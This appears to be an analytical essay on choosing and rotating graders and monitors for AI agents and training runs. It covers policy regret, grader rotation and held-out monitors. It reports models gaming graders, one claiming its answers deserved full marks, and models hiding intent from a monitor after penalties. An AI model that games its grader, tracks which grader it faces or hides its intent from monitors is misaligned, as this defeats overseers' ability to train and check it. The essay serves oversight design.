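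The results are better if the adversary's memory is limited, so that only the current choice and the m before it affect the loss. The cost of switching is a simple example with m = 1. If reviewers are slower in the first week after a change because B writes its reports differently, the loss depends on this week's monitor and last week's. For such cases, Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary algorithm into one with low policy regret by making it change its mind less often. The algorithm keeps each choice for a batch of τ rounds, then learns only from the average loss over the batch. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is larger than m, its policy regret is at most

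τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the ordinary regret over the T/τ batches, multiplied by the batch length. The middle term allows for up to m rounds at the start of each batch in which the agents are still reacting to an earlier monitor. The last term covers any unfinished batch at the end. With the best batch length, policy regret for EXP3 grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

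This is too slow to guarantee much for monitoring. Suppose a round is a week, each week's loss is between 0 and 1, the agents take up to four weeks to adjust, and the developer keeps each monitor for 13 weeks at a time. Over ten years, the bound is about 430, while the largest possible total loss is 520. Comparing the developer with a sequence that switches monitors s times, instead of with one fixed monitor, adds s × τ to the bound.

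The method still suggests a better kind of trial, in which B stays in charge for longer than the agents need to adjust. In a shadow run, the developer sees only how B scores transcripts produced under A. To see how agents behave under B, it has to put B in charge. If the developer knows roughly how long the agents take to adjust, it can leave that period out of the comparison, a refinement that Arora and colleagues also analyse. If the monitor works in real time and the agents start every session afresh, the developer can get an answer sooner by assigning sessions to A or B at random and comparing what the agents do under each.

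Neither approach accounts for the effects of training. Old verdicts influence every later session through the model's weights, and often influence successor models too, so there may be no useful limit on m. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) treats a fully adaptive adversary as one with infinite memory, and concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against it.

### Graders in training

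A developer who trains a model against a grader wants the model to adapt to it by producing whatever scores highly. The model's outputs therefore depend on the grader, so there is no fixed set of cases that two graders could both have scored from the beginning to the end of a run.

Training also lasts long enough for new graders to appear before it ends. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as many rounds in which a reward model or an AI judge scores new outputs. Large reinforcement learning runs take weeks. One model, Beam, trained this way for four weeks and made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At OpenAI's autumn 2026 release pace, two or three new models could come out during a run that long.

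Changing the grader in the middle of a run changes what the run is training for, and how much this matters depends on how the new scores differ from the old ones. Many runs use GRPO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. If the new grader adds a point to every score, the point cancels out. If it ranks answers differently, the model starts learning something else, and habits that the old grader encouraged will remain unless the new one penalises them. If it gives nearly every answer the same score, much of the training signal disappears. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, gave 93% of research proposals the same score. If each answer in a group of 16 had a 93% chance of getting the same score, all 16 would get it about 31% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

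Keeping the same grader carries the opposite risk, because the longer a model trains against it, the more chances the model has to find answers that the grader overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Zhang and Yang trace the idea that a model can "farm" an imperfect stand-in for quality to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023. Zhang and Yang looked for the effect in loops where a model revised research proposals over six rounds to satisfy a judge. They detected no moderate or large gains specific to one judge. But six rounds of revision, with no memory between calls, give a model far less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes than 100 million attempts do.

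Updating the grader doesn't help if the update comes from the same training as the model it grades. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, graded its own answers from 0 to 9 while it trained on those grades, so the grader changed at every step. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models all differed somewhat. One learned to announce in its answers that they deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model had no grading criteria, so the result is little evidence of how often a proper grader would fail in this way. But it suggests that a new grader should get its standards from somewhere other than the model in training.

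### The disagreement over rotation

A developer with several graders could pick one at random to score each prompt, so that any one grader's bias has less effect on training. Suppose grader A gives an extra point to answers that end with a confident summary, but the summary makes the answer worse, and every grader deducts 0.4 points for that. If A is the only grader, adding the summary raises the score by 0.6 points, so training encourages it. If A is one of four graders, the extra point is worth only 0.25 points on average, which is less than the 0.4-point deduction, so training discourages the summary.

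Rotating graders helps only with errors that the graders don't share. If all four give higher scores to confident summaries, rotation changes nothing. Models from one family often make the same mistakes, so rotating A with its direct successors might achieve very little.

The argument against rotation is that it may reward a more general habit. Suppose each of the four graders has its own weakness, and exploiting it adds one point but also subtracts 0.4. A model that can tell which grader it faces, and exploits that grader's weakness, gains 0.6 every time. Rotation has removed the reward for one bad habit but still rewards working out what each grader rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. In this example, that principle favours the flexible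 habit over the fixed one.

A framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research gives this worry some theoretical support. Trait Selection Decomposition, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

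A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. On each attempt at a task, the AI either thinks about how to get a high reward or applies what it knows about that kind of task. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. With few environments, task-specific skill can improve fast enough to dominate. With more environments, the AI can practice reward-seeking in all of them, so reward-seeking can dominate even if it was very rare at the start. This requires reward-seeking to perform better on average and to carry over at least as well as task-specific skill does. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for a reward-seeker's performance on it, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is unrealistic.

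Both predictions concern varied environments, and neither work establishes that they extend to varied graders. The extension is plausible, because a grader helps determine what succeeds in an environment. Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, says models already seem to reason about their likely graders in general, not just about one particular grader. Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function.

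There are also good reasons to doubt it. Variety favours anything that carries over well, which need not be reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives arithmetic as an example. Honest effort would also do well under every grader if the graders are mostly right. Lambert puts the number of environments in agentic training at about a million, so using four graders instead of one may add little variety that matters.

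It is also unclear how readily training produces reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is only one model, and its training may have been too different from o3's for the two results to conflict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a broader family of motivations, and considers it far from certain that motivations of this kind will arise.

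In the example, a model that guesses its grader correctly in a share r of cases gains r − 0.4 points on average by playing to the weakness of the grader it guesses, so this raises its score only if r is above 40%. With four graders, random guessing is right 25% of the time. A developer who rotates graders should therefore avoid giving clues to which one is in use, such as a different prompt format for each grader, or one grader for coding and another for essays.

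Averaging all four graders' scores on every answer seems even safer than rotating graders. Exploiting one grader's weakness then raises the score by only a quarter of a point, even if the model knows which graders are used. But averaging takes four times as many grading calls and, like rotation, doesn't protect against a weakness that all the graders share.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

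A developer whose monitor catches an agent cheating may want to train the agent on the monitor's verdicts. OpenAI tested a version of this with a model that read other models' reasoning and detected when they were exploiting loopholes. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising the "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent. The monitor would then have flagged less misbehaviour while becoming less useful.

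Monitors can still read what happens in training, as OpenAI's do, without teaching the models anything about the monitor, as long as the verdicts don't affect the reward. Developers who act on the alarms still create some selection pressure. For example, choosing whichever of ten versions raised the fewest alarms favours versions that the monitor misjudges, though this pressure is very weak compared with that from millions of graded attempts.

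Using the same model as both grader and monitor can reduce the share of misbehaviour it detects, even if no agent learns to hide anything. Suppose agents would misbehave in 100 cases without further training, and model A can detect 80 of them. The developer trains the agents with A as the grader, which removes 90% of the cases A can detect and none of the rest. That leaves 8 cases that A can detect and 20 that it can't. Misbehaviour has fallen by 72%, so the training was worthwhile. But although A hasn't changed, its recall as a monitor has fallen from 80% to 29%.

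How much B would help as the monitor depends on how much its errors overlap with A's. With 90% recall and errors independent of A's, B would catch about 25 of the remaining 28 cases. If B is closely related to A and all 10 of its misses are among A's 20, it would catch only 18, or 64%. Holding B out of training therefore protects the developer much less if a closely related model does the grading. Using the same model for grading and monitoring, with a different prompt for each, probably protects the developer even less.

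So when a new model B arrives, the developer also has to decide whether it is more valuable as a grader or as a monitor that no agent has trained against. The developer can postpone that choice by starting B as a monitor, because a held-out monitor can become a grader later. But once agents have trained on B's scores, B can no longer be an independent check on those agents or on models built from them. Even without such training, later models may learn more about a monitor that stays in use for a long time. A steady supply of new models makes both problems easier to manage, as long as the developer keeps out of training at least one good monitor from a different family than the graders.
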